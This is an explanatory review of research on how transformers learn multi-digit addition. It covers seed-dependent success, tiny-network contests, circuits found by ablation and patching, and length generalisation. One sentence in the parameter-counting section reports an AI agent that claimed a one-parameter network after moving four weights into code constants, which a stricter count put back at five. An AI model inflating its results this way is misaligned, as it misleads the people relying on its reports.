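The mean over seeds can also change abruptly, because averaging smooths a curve only if the share of successful runs changes gradually. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, and varied how many of the example statements had a clause nested in the middle. At 10%, the mean score on a test of English grammar jumped from near zero to 80%.

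### Clusters without all-or-nothing scoring

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score to check whether exact match had caused the clusters. They measured the network's loss on each token under teacher forcing, took the highest loss in each sum, and averaged these values over all the test sums.

They chose the worst token because the networks made few errors, which an average over tokens would hide. If a network gives the right digit a probability of 90% in 40 places and 1% in one place, its average loss is about 0.2, but its worst-token loss is 4.6. The worst-token loss has no pass/fail threshold, so it improves gradually as a network gets better at its weakest digit.

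The runs still formed two clusters, and did so again when Zhao and colleagues scored each network by the lowest probability it gave to any correct token. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't be the only cause of the clusters. This is evidence against a simple version of the metric-based explanation, in which a better score would turn every jump into a smooth curve. But the result also gives some support to people who expect gradual change, because the chance of success can rise gradually even when no single network is halfway to a solution.

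### The smallest size at which any run succeeds

Zhao and colleagues compared the scores at each size with those at the largest size to find the size at which the high cluster first appears. They measured how far the scores would have to move to turn one set into the other. This distance dropped sharply when the networks reached three layers in one series and two heads in the other, because highly successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for learning the task. Success became the most common result only at larger sizes, where the distribution was changing gradually.

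The exact depth threshold is unclear. The main text gives it as three layers, but an appendix lists two-layer networks among those with the clearest pair of clusters.

It is also hard to show that a network is too small. If all 200 runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and another training method might raise it. Such an experiment finds the smallest size at which one training method sometimes works.

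### The same pattern in language models

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and tested it on new MMLU questions.

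| Model | MMLU share of the training mix | Scores across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | most near zero |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | one cluster near zero, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | above 20% | all around 25% or higher |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | all around 25% or higher |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the models near zero were failing to produce valid answers. The clusters mostly separate models that had relearned the answer format from those that had not. The original models could already answer in this format, and every run kept most of their weights, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about how a new ability first appears.

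The clusters also appeared in the models' loss on the exam questions, but the loss on the training data as a whole formed one smooth cluster. For the smaller model at 10%, a statistical test on the exam loss rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The evidence on the larger model is less certain, because the main text reports 80 runs and an appendix reports 20. If there were only 20, a failure rate of up to 14% could have gone unnoticed.

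*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Pythia models that other researchers had trained from scratch, rather than taking the shortcut of replacing layers. There were ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

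In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the same model, so the jump does not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. They mainly used a single prompt per task because a model learned to solve different prompts at slightly different times, and averaging over many prompts would make the jump look more gradual.

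### The smallest network that can add

AdderBoard is a contest to make very small networks succeed, and a network has to succeed only once, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured how often networks of a given size succeed. Papailiopoulos started the contest after setting two AI coding agents the same task. Anthropic's Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. By April 2026, the smallest trained network in the contest's table had 62 parameters, about a hundredth as many as Claude Code's.

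| Parameters | Numbers in the list for each token position | Some of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | 16 | tried a range of sizes |
| 777 | 7 | same weights for reading and writing digits, easier sums first |
| 311 | 4 | thinner weight matrices |
| 62 | 3 | digits placed on an arc, several shared matrices |

Entrants saved parameters mainly by restricting the weights. A matrix with 7 rows and 14 columns has 98 weights, but writing it as the product of a 7 × 3 and a 3 × 14 matrix takes only 63. A network that represents each of the ten digits by two numbers normally needs 20 parameters to do so. If the digits are evenly spaced along an arc, three parameters are enough: the radius, the starting angle and the step between digits.

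These restrictions build part of the solution into the design. For example, Zarechnev arranged the digit positions in a fixed spiral that repeats every ten places, so the network didn't have to learn how to represent position. Its count of 57 parameters therefore excludes the knowledge of addition that Zarechnev built into the design.

Papailiopoulos's page also records that several researchers saw accuracy drop sharply at about 800 parameters. The networks with 777 parameters or fewer show that this was not a limit for transformers in general. The notes on Claude Code's entry mention an earlier apparent threshold of 16 numbers per token position, but later entrants succeeded with three. Both thresholds depended on the designs and training methods that people had tried at the time.

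Zhao and colleagues found that the size at which some runs succeed can be well below the size at which most do. The AdderBoard contest is a search for the smaller size, and its table lists successes without the number of failed runs that came before them. A researcher who trains one network per size is more likely to find the larger size.

### How to count parameters

The record for the smallest network with hand-set weights depends partly on how parameters are counted. *TinyAdder* presents a hand-set network with nine parameters and admits to "pushing the rules" by counting repeated values only once. In *Infinity Machine*, an AI agent designed a five-parameter network, then reported a one-parameter version after turning the other four weights into constants in the program code. A stricter count restored the total to five.

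The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest, but according to its *About the Addition Competition*, frozen parameters also count, as do most other numbers stored with the model. Zarechnev's network has ten frozen values that AdderBoard leaves out, so the same network could be counted as having 67 parameters under Paradigm's rules.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

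Training can miss weights that would work, which helps explain why the smallest trained network in the April table has 62 parameters and the smallest hand-set one has only 10. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, so it can reach a solution only if partly correct weights along the way already reduce the loss. A person setting the weights by hand can directly choose values that work only in exact combination.

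For example, one entry with 36 hand-set parameters uses attention to give each digit ten times the weight of the next, so that the weighted digits add up to the value of the whole number. The entry uses 64-bit arithmetic because the usual 32-bit format keeps only about seven significant digits, too few for a ten-digit number.

Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* describes the same gap for a network that replaces attention with a fixed window over three neighbouring columns. In theory, about ten parameters should be enough if the window weights the columns in the ratio 1:10:100, but Liu found these weights hard to learn, and some of the network's units can stop responding during training. The network Liu managed to train has 181 parameters.

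Liu estimates that the ten-parameter design would be 99.5% accurate, failing only when three carries in a row matter. The 99.5% is probably accuracy per digit. Such a carry chain occurs in about 3.6% of random ten-digit sums, so the design would get about 96% of whole answers right, below the contest's 99% mark.

Zarechnev calls the difference in size between hand-set and trained networks the "discoverability gap" and estimates that trained networks need about 1.4 times as many parameters. That estimate compares the trained network of 57 parameters with a hand-set one of 40. With the hand-set network of 10 parameters instead, the ratio is 5.7. The gap will keep changing as people find better designs of either kind.

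If a small network can represent the solution, larger ones may succeed more often because they have more chances to find it. Baherwani and colleagues tested this idea on a toy task with 16 random bits. For each output bit, the network had to work out which three input bits mattered and whether an odd number of them were 1. Adding attention heads consistently improved results, and a network with 128 heads of the smallest possible size learned the task quickly. They suggest that each head searches separately for the right bits. In another task, where the heads also had to store information about a changing rule, such small heads learned more slowly, so extra heads help only if each one is large enough for its job.

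### A size threshold belongs to a recipe

The smallest model size that works depends on the notation, the training sums, the network design, the training settings and the number of attempts. For example, Zarechnev's change to the carry practice in MicroAdder's training raised the success rate from about one seed in ten to three out of three, although the network had one fewer parameter.

The early recipe gave the network extra carry sums until it got more than 90% of digits right, then removed them. Its accuracy fell without them, which brought them back. When the share of carry sums was high, this cycle never settled, but a fixed schedule avoids it.

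The new success rate is uncertain after three successes in three runs, because a recipe that worked for 37% of seeds would produce the same result about one time in twenty. Zarechnev lists only one successful seed each for the 67-parameter and 57-parameter networks, so their success rates are unknown.

Stopping training too early can also make a network look too small for the task. In a typical run, the network got 50% to 70% of digits right after 20,000 steps but almost no whole answers. Exact-match accuracy then jumped above 90% within a few thousand steps, swung between 50% and 100% for a while, and settled at 100% after about 80,000 steps.

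Some restrictions failed in a larger network but worked in a smaller one. A network with 170 parameters reached only 61.5% accuracy when its three normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between stages, shared one set of weights. With the thinnest possible attention output matrix, it scored 0.08%. The 74-parameter network used both restrictions and made no errors on the contest's test. The two networks also differed in width, number of attention heads and training, so no single change explains the difference in results.

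The amount of training data can determine whether a network of a given size learns a task. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters to multiply two pairs of digits, add the products and give the last digit of the total. With about 800 of the 10,000 possible questions in training, none of ten seeds succeeded. The same network was able to learn the task with more data, as four of ten seeds succeeded with 2,000 questions and all ten with 3,000.

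Runs with the same seed can also give different results. Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and so how it rounds them. This switched 49 of 300 runs between success and failure, but the overall success rate did not detectably change. Another laboratory could therefore confirm the success rate even if it couldn't reproduce a particular run.

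## The procedures that small and large models learn

Two networks that get every test sum right may still add in different ways. Researchers cannot detect the difference from test scores, so they look inside the networks. They can print every weight and internal value, but these numbers alone do not show how a network adds. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a set of network parts that together carry out one identifiable computation, and test whether each part does what they think it does.

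### How researchers find a circuit

The easiest way to start studying a model's procedure is to plot its attention weights. At each position, an attention head gives a weight to every token it can read. If a head at the equals sign of 478+356= gives almost all its weight to the 4 and the 3, it is probably collecting the hundreds digits. The plot shows which digits the head reads, but not what the rest of the network does with them.

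Ablation means switching off a part of the model to see which answers go wrong. Researchers replace the part's output with zeros or with its average over many sums. If only sums with carries fail, the part probably handles carries. The method can miss a part that has a backup, because the answers stay the same when only one of the two is switched off.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two sums and copy some internal values from one run into the other. This lets them predict a specific wrong answer. *Modular Arithmetic* gives the example of 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If a group of neurons handles only the units digit, copying its values from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 573. That result is strong evidence that the neurons have this role, because damage to the network would be unlikely to produce exactly 573.

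Researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity, such as the tens digit of the answer, from the network's internal values. If a probe succeeds, the values contain information about the quantity, but the network may not use that information.

### A one-layer network

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, applied some of these methods to a one-layer transformer with three attention heads. The model added two five-digit numbers and wrote a six-digit answer from left to right. They had also trained networks with two and four heads, but chose three because that made the heads' roles easiest to tell apart.

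From the equals sign onwards, the heads move through the columns from left to right, one column apart, so at each step they cover three neighbouring columns. To write the thousands digit, the network combines three pieces of information:

| Column | What the head supplies | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | last digit of the column's sum, before any carry | 10 |
| Hundreds | the digits make a carry, add up to 9, or neither | 3 |
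| Tens | the digits make a carry or not | 2 |

That gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, each with one correct answer digit. Quirke and Barez think the feed-forward network stores all 60 like a lookup table, but they did not test this.

On sums without carries, switching off the attention head that reads the digit's own column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, which is worse than guessing uniformly among ten digits (2.3). Switching off either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Ablation also showed that all the network's useful computation happens at six positions, none of them before the equals sign, and that each position mainly affects one answer digit.

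This procedure cannot follow a carry through two columns whose digits add up to 9. An example is 445 + 556, which the network would read as 00445+00556:

| Answer digit | Own column | Next column | Column after that | Written | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9, so no carry | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 11, so a carry | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 11, so a carry | not needed | 0 | 0 |
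| Units | 11 | none | none | 1 | 1 |

The result is 1 instead of 1,001 because the carry starts in the units column, and the thousands column is three columns away, too far for the carry to reach.

A later paper by the same group reports a different wrong answer for a similar sum. The one-layer network answered 555 + 446 with 0901, as if it looked only one column to the right. But a one-column method would fail on about 17% of random five-digit sums, while the two-column method would fail on 1.35%. When the group retrained a one-layer network, it made 12,621 errors in a million questions, or 1.26%. If those questions were random, that rate is close to what the two-column method would produce, even though the single example suggests a one-column method.

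Quirke and Barez trained a second network with a different random seed and training algorithm, and it had the same strengths and the same weakness. They did not work out how the network computes the first two answer digits, which it learns faster than the middle ones.

### Resolving carries from left to right

The later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), has since grown into a study of 46 networks. A network with two layers of three heads each solved the carry problem, which neither extra heads nor extra practice on long carries had solved in the one-layer network. Most of the networks have two or three layers, and they handle numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The researchers built carry chains and other difficult cases into 60% of the training questions.

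A network counted as accurate if it made fewer than ten errors in a million questions, an accuracy above 99.999%. A network that both added and subtracted had to meet this standard on each operation.

| Task | Networks trained | Accurate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction | 7 | 2 |
| Both | 23 | 14 |

Quirke and colleagues derived a method from the accurate networks that works from left to right. It first marks each column as carrying, not carrying or, if the digits add up to 9, uncertain. It then combines neighbouring columns by keeping the left column's value unless it is uncertain, in which case it takes the value from the right. The units column is never uncertain, because no carry can enter it.

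In 445 + 556, each column becomes complete when the network reads the matching digit of the second number:

| Digit just read | Column sum | Carry from this column | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | uncertain | uncertain |
| 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | uncertain | uncertain |
| 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 | yes | yes |

The 6 determines all the carries at once. The thousands digit is 1, the hundreds and tens columns each add up to 9 + 1 = 10 and so leave a 0, and the units digit is 1. The answer is 1,001. If the last digit were 4 instead, the units would add up to 9, no column would carry, and the answer would be 999.

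Subtraction works the same way, with borrowing instead of carrying. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, does not if the upper digit is larger, and is uncertain if they are equal. In 325 − 329, the hundreds and tens are uncertain until the units, 5 and 9, require a borrow. A borrow that runs past the highest column means the answer is negative, so the network has to subtract the first number from the second and write −004.

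Quirke and colleagues programmed the addition method and ran it on a million sums without an error. This shows the method is correct, but they needed other tests to find out whether the networks use it.

### Testing the method on the networks

The researchers wrote a program to search each network for the parts that the method requires. A suitable part must read the right digits, come after the parts it depends on, and affect the expected answers when switched off. The search found a complete set in all 27 accurate networks that add. But a large network has many candidates, so a search for particular parts can find them too easily.

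A stronger test is to keep only the parts that the search identified, which were 48 of 152 in a five-digit addition network. The network kept 94% of its accuracy when the other parts' outputs were replaced by averages, but none when a random set of 48 parts was kept instead. With a harsher replacement for the missing outputs, the identified parts preserved 62%. They therefore account for most of the network's accuracy, but the network also uses the other parts to some extent.

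In the same test on a six-digit network that both adds and subtracts, the identified parts kept about 90% of the accuracy on addition, but only about half on subtractions with a positive answer and 37% on those with a negative one. The search had missed several heads that supply the same borrow, because switching off any one of them had almost no effect. Restoring about ten parts brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%.

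Quirke and colleagues tested long carries with activation patching on four networks, two that only add and two that also subtract. When they changed only the carry that should decide a digit, only that digit changed. When they moved the internal carry signal gradually from "no carry" to "carry", the effect on the answer switched abruptly. This is relevant to the debate about smooth improvement because, if such a signal strengthened gradually during training, the digit could still change suddenly from wrong to right.

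The written method describes what the networks calculate better than when they calculate it. The method settles every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign. In the networks, each column's own carry was ready early, but the result of a carry through several columns appeared only when the network used it to produce the answer. The delay was two tokens for five- or six-digit numbers and three tokens for eight-digit numbers. The tests also did not show that any single head picks out the column that decides a carry.

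The accurate networks all do the same required calculations, but different heads do them in different networks. Some networks also calculate a simple carry value that the method does not need. Networks that handle longer numbers have more backup parts. Networks that both add and subtract use many parts for both. One of these started with 48 useful parts copied from an addition network. After training, 42 of them still helped with addition, and 40 helped with subtractions that have a positive answer.

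Even an accurate network can contain a shortcut. A network that adds and subtracts six-digit numbers starts to estimate the sign of the answer after reading only the first digit, since an 8 or 9 makes a positive answer more likely. Later calculations have to correct the estimate when it is wrong.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar separation of steps in two-layer networks that write all three answer digits at once. The first layer adds the digits in each column, attention in the second layer determines where carries go, and the last feed-forward layer adds the carries. With that last layer removed, the networks still got at least 90% of the digits right in sums without carries, but when only the tens column produced a carry, the hundreds digit was right in 14% of sums and exactly one too low in the other 86%. These networks do not write from left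 to right, so the separation between adding digits and adding carries does not depend on writing order.

### Pretrained models

The circuits that researchers have found in pretrained models look less like school arithmetic. Most of the evidence comes from short sums in open models:

| What researchers found | Models | Numbers | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on helices | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 99 | replace a number's internal values with values from a fitted helix |
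| Many partial rules | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | single tokens, up to about 1,000 in Llama 3 | switch off the neurons that follow a rule |
| Separate circuits for each digit | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | three digits, mostly without carries | copy one digit's neurons from another sum |

#### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent a number partly as a point on a line and partly as positions on circles. Together, a line and a circle make a helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the full description of a number a consists of nine values:

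a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle with T = 10, numbers with the same units digit share a position. On the circle with T = 2, even numbers are at one point and odd numbers at another.

A model can add two numbers by adding their angles, without producing a carry at any step. For 48 + 76 on the T = 10 circle, 8 tenths of a turn plus 6 tenths is 14 tenths, which ends at the same place as 4 tenths, so the answer ends in 4. The T = 100 circle gives the last two digits, 24, and the position on the line distinguishes 24 from 124.

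Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replacing the model's internal values for that number. Inserting the true values for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 on average, while inserting the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21. A general-purpose statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of the information about the first number that GPT-J uses to add.

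In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, which later layers turn into an answer. How the model computes the sum's helix from the other two is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they could not isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J or Pythia, although Llama was the most accurate at these sums (98%, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia).

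#### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each of these neurons makes some answers slightly more likely, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely answer.

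In the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

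The helices and the rules may partly describe the same neurons. Many important neurons in GPT-J follow waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A neuron that peaks at every fifth answer could equally be described by the rule "remainder 4 after division by 5". Researchers still disagree about whether these neurons work together as one general method or as a collection of separate rules. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only one part of the collection.

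They also tracked the rules through Pythia-6.9B's training and found that the model acquired the final set gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000. But they started at the first saved version that was already good at arithmetic, so the result does not show whether the ability first appeared gradually or suddenly.

#### Rough size and exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds numbers using two parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other finds its exact last digit. The second path works like a lookup table, so for numbers ending in 6 and 9 it favours answers ending in 5.

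For 46 + 29, knowing that the final digit is 5 would leave 65, 75 and 85 as the nearest candidates. Any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would then pick out 75, so the model would get the carry right without computing it as a separate step. The rough path, which estimates the sum, resembles the line in the helix account, and the exact path, which finds the final digit, resembles the circle with T = 10.

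#### Separate circuits for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* looked for neurons whose activity depended on one column of the sum. The researchers replaced these neurons' values with those from another sum and checked whether only the matching answer digit changed. The table shows how often the answer they predicted, such as 573 in the earlier example, became the model's top choice.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
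|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These models write a three-digit answer as a single token, so the token format does not force them to treat the digits separately. The separation is also incomplete. When the researchers copied the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the predicted answer, in which only the units digit changes, gained 31 percentage points of probability, but an answer in which the tens digit also changes gained 11. The circuits in Llama 3 8B are large, including on average about 60% of the neurons in each layer studied, far more than the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

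The main experiments left out carries, but a smaller one on Llama 3 8B included them. The researchers copied the units neurons from 347 + 415, where the units carry, into 347 + 231. If these neurons also handled the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, 572 gained the most probability, so the model probably handles the carry elsewhere.

*Modular Arithmetic* also suggests that the partial rules might be pieces of the digit circuits, which would reconcile them with its own results. In a small sample of neurons from Llama 3 8B, one that responded to answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit, and one that responded to even answers belonged to the units circuit.

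### Where small and large models agree

Attention and feed-forward layers play similar roles in small and large models. In GPT-J, as in the networks of Quirke and Barez, attention mainly brings together the information needed for a sum, and feed-forward layers then do most of the calculation. Rotation also appears in both. Nanda and colleagues' small network for clock arithmetic added numbers by rotating them around circles, which gave Kantamneni and Tegmark the idea for their account of addition in large models. But clock arithmetic has no columns of digits, so the similarity provides little evidence about how networks handle carries.

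Kruthoff's separation between column sums and carries has a counterpart in the carry experiment on Llama 3 8B. Kruthoff also looked for direct matches to the small networks in three language models that process numbers digit by digit. All three had attention heads that lined up the columns of four-digit sums, much as heads in the small networks do. Switching off two of these heads lowered accuracy from 87% to 30% in Llemma 7B and from 85% to about 35% in Zephyr 7B. Kruthoff tried different pairs until one had an effect, so the drop shows that these heads matter but not that the rest of the small networks' method is present. Kruthoff calls the evidence suggestive.

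Models that write one digit at a time come closest to matching the one-layer network's weakness. Baeumel and colleagues, whose tests on sorted sums pointed to a one-column lookahead, also probed Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B just before the models wrote the hundreds digit. The probes could read the answer's tens digit much better than its units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time. *Modular Arithmetic* found something similar in Gemma 2 9B, which at the same point had a large hundreds circuit, a smaller tens circuit and no units circuit.

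But the units affect the hundreds digit only through their carry, so a model could keep the carry and discard the units digit of the answer. A probe for the carry would therefore test the explanation more directly, and patching the carry would show whether the model uses it.

None of these studies of pretrained models found the full method, in which a model marks a carry as uncertain and resolves it from columns further right. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large models use it, and they note that Claude 3.5 Haiku has different circuits. They do show that researchers can recover a method from a trained network and test it in detail. To find out whether a pretrained model uses the same method, researchers would need to test that model separately on sums with long carry chains.

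### Tokens and training data

Tokenisation explains part of the difference. A model that reads 347 as one token does not need to line up columns, so a circle or a range of answers is a natural way to represent the calculation. A model that reads each digit as a separate token does need to line them up, and the attention heads that Kruthoff found do this. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they might have reached a different conclusion with models that use one token per digit.

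Researchers describe Llama 3 8B both as a collection of rules and as a set of digit circuits because they chose different sums and looked for different patterns. Tokenisation cannot explain the difference, since the model and its tokens are the same in both accounts. Short sums also make the accounts hard to tell apart, because rotation, partial rules and a rough estimate with an exact last digit can all give the right answer on numbers below 100.

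Training data probably matters as well. Quirke and colleagues deliberately trained their networks on many sums with long carries, so a method that ignored long carries would have failed often. Such carries are rare in random sums, so a model trained mostly on random sums gains little accuracy by learning to handle them. Ordinary text also uses numbers for dates, prices and quantities, so training on it may favor learning about approximate size or round numbers over learning to add column by column.

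Comparing small and pretrained networks suggests that tokenization alone does not produce the circles. The addition networks in *Convergent Evolution* lacked the corresponding patterns when most numbers were single tokens. GPT-J has them even though it too reads such short numbers as single tokens. Its training text may have helped produce them, but the models also differ in size and design. To separate these causes, researchers could train one design on the same sums with one-digit and three-digit tokens, repeat both runs with ordinary text mixed in, and apply the same patching tests to all four networks.

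## Adding numbers longer than those in training

The school method of addition works for numbers of any length, so a network that had learned it from ten-digit sums could also add 11-digit or 1,000-digit numbers. Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for getting correct answers on numbers longer than any in the training data. Transformers usually fail at this unless the designer helps them, and a model can be almost perfect on ten-digit sums yet fail on 11-digit ones.

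Exact match falls gradually as answers get longer, even if digit accuracy stays the same. With 99.9% digit accuracy and independent errors, exact match would be about 99% on ten-digit answers and 90% on 100-digit answers. This decline is too gradual to explain a collapse just past the training length.

### Why one more digit can be too many

Many transformers learn a separate code for each position in the text. An addition problem with two 10-digit numbers and an 11-digit answer takes up 33 tokens, including the plus and equals signs, while one with two 11-digit numbers and a 12-digit answer takes up 36. If the network has trained only on the shorter problems, its codes for positions 34 to 36 still have their random starting values.

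The designer can train the later position codes by starting each sum at a random position, but this isn't enough. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) found that shifting the positions on other small tasks improved performance on longer inputs but did not make it perfect. Removing the position codes gave similar results.

The network also has to find the two digits of each column. When both numbers have n digits, matching digits are n + 1 tokens apart. Training on up to ten digits covers distances of up to 11, but adding two 11-digit numbers requires a distance of 12. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found that when models trained on up to ten digits made errors on 11-digit problems, they had often added digits next to the correct ones. Writing the matching digits side by side in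 the question only moved the mistake to neighbouring positions in the answer.

Longer numbers also allow longer carry chains. In an 11-digit sum, a carry from the units can pass through the other ten columns, one more than in a ten-digit sum. This happens in only about one random 11-digit sum in 22 billion, so it cannot explain why a model fails on random ones. But a model must handle such carries to add all long numbers correctly. Price and colleagues' Neural GPUs, for example, did well on long random sums but failed on sums with long carries.

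### The short-program conjecture

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which tasks transformers can still do when inputs are longer than those in training. They started from RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. A RASP program can change each token separately or gather information from other positions, as attention does. It cannot contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L, also forbids most arithmetic on positions. A program can compare two positions or step to the next one, but it cannot calculate where the middle of the input is.

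*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer is likely to handle inputs longer than those in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs. The conjecture concerns only how the trained transformer behaves and does not imply that it contains the program.

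A short program can copy a string of distinct symbols by repeatedly finding where the last symbol it wrote appears in the input, then writing the symbol that follows. Networks trained on strings of up to 40 distinct symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string contains only two symbols, repeated many times, this lookup no longer identifies a unique place, and the networks failed on strings longer than those in training.

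Plain addition has no simple program of this kind. Lining up the columns takes arithmetic on positions, and writing the highest digit first requires carries from columns the model has not yet written. In Zhou, Bradley and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell to chance on sums five or more tokens longer than the training sums.

They removed both obstacles by reversing the output and adding index hints, which are letters that label the columns. The sum 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, with the answer b1a9. To write the digit after b, the model looks up the digits after b in the question, 4 and 7, and writes 1. It then looks up the digits after a, 5 and 3, adds the carry, and writes 9.

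On random sums, index hints let networks add longer numbers whether they wrote the highest digit or the units first. The researchers then tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chain. Most of the 20 runs that wrote the units first got these sums right once the training numbers had more than 40 digits, but no network that wrote the highest digit first generalized to them. Networks using that order did succeed when the researchers changed the training data so that every length of carry chain was equally common. This supports the part of the conjecture about varied data, since a shortcut that ignores long chains no longer fits the training sums.

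One weakness of the conjecture is that it relies on people to judge which tasks have a short program. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues classed a task as hard if they could not write a short program for it, but someone else might later. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn. They expect a large transformer with random starting weights to mix many computations together until one happens to be worth strengthening.

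### Index hints and the random seed

Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined index hints and reversed output with two ways of handling position. One, called FIRE, adjusts attention according to the distance between two tokens, relative to the length of the text so far. The other draws position numbers at random from a range larger than the test will need and keeps them in order. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained a network with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right.

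The other runs varied widely, although all ten had almost zero training loss and were perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training data changed the result. According to McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, the runs ranged from near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit numbers to 0% on 90-digit numbers. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of runs in a similar test. A researcher therefore cannot tell from scores on training lengths alone which network will handle longer numbers.

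Making the network larger did not solve the problem. A network with 5 million parameters scored 80% on 100-digit sums, higher than a network with 268 million parameters. Stronger weight decay did not solve it either, and only slightly improved the chance of a good run.

Apart from two runs that scored close to zero, more than 90% of the errors in 100-digit answers were single-digit mistakes. The errors were about equally common with and without a carry, and Zhou, Alon and colleagues concluded that carries were not a major obstacle. But about 96% of random 100-digit sums contain no carry that passes through three or more columns, so their test provides little evidence about long chains. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues' reversed networks passed a test on the longest chains, which is better evidence.

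### One position code per column

Index hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write the hints as well as the digits. Two groups independently put the same information into the position codes instead. In 653 + 049 = 0702, for example, the 3, the 9 and the final 2 receive the same code, so the network can find the digits in a column by matching their codes.

McLeish and colleagues' version, called Abacus embeddings, numbers the digits within each number, starting with the units. During training, the numbering starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so even short sums train the higher codes. Networks trained for one day on a single graphics card, on numbers of up to 20 digits, scored up to 99% on 100-digit sums. They worked on numbers of up to 120 digits, which is about where the trained codes ran out, because a 20-digit number that starts at 100 uses codes up to 119.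 A wider range of starting values should extend the limit, but the designer has to choose that range before training.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, used the same idea with zero-padded numbers and reversed answers. After training on up to 30 digits, their one-layer networks had a median exact-match accuracy above 95% on 200-digit sums across eight runs, which is stronger evidence than a single best run. But the researchers also used 200-digit sums to choose which saved version of each network to test, so the longer sums influenced the result.

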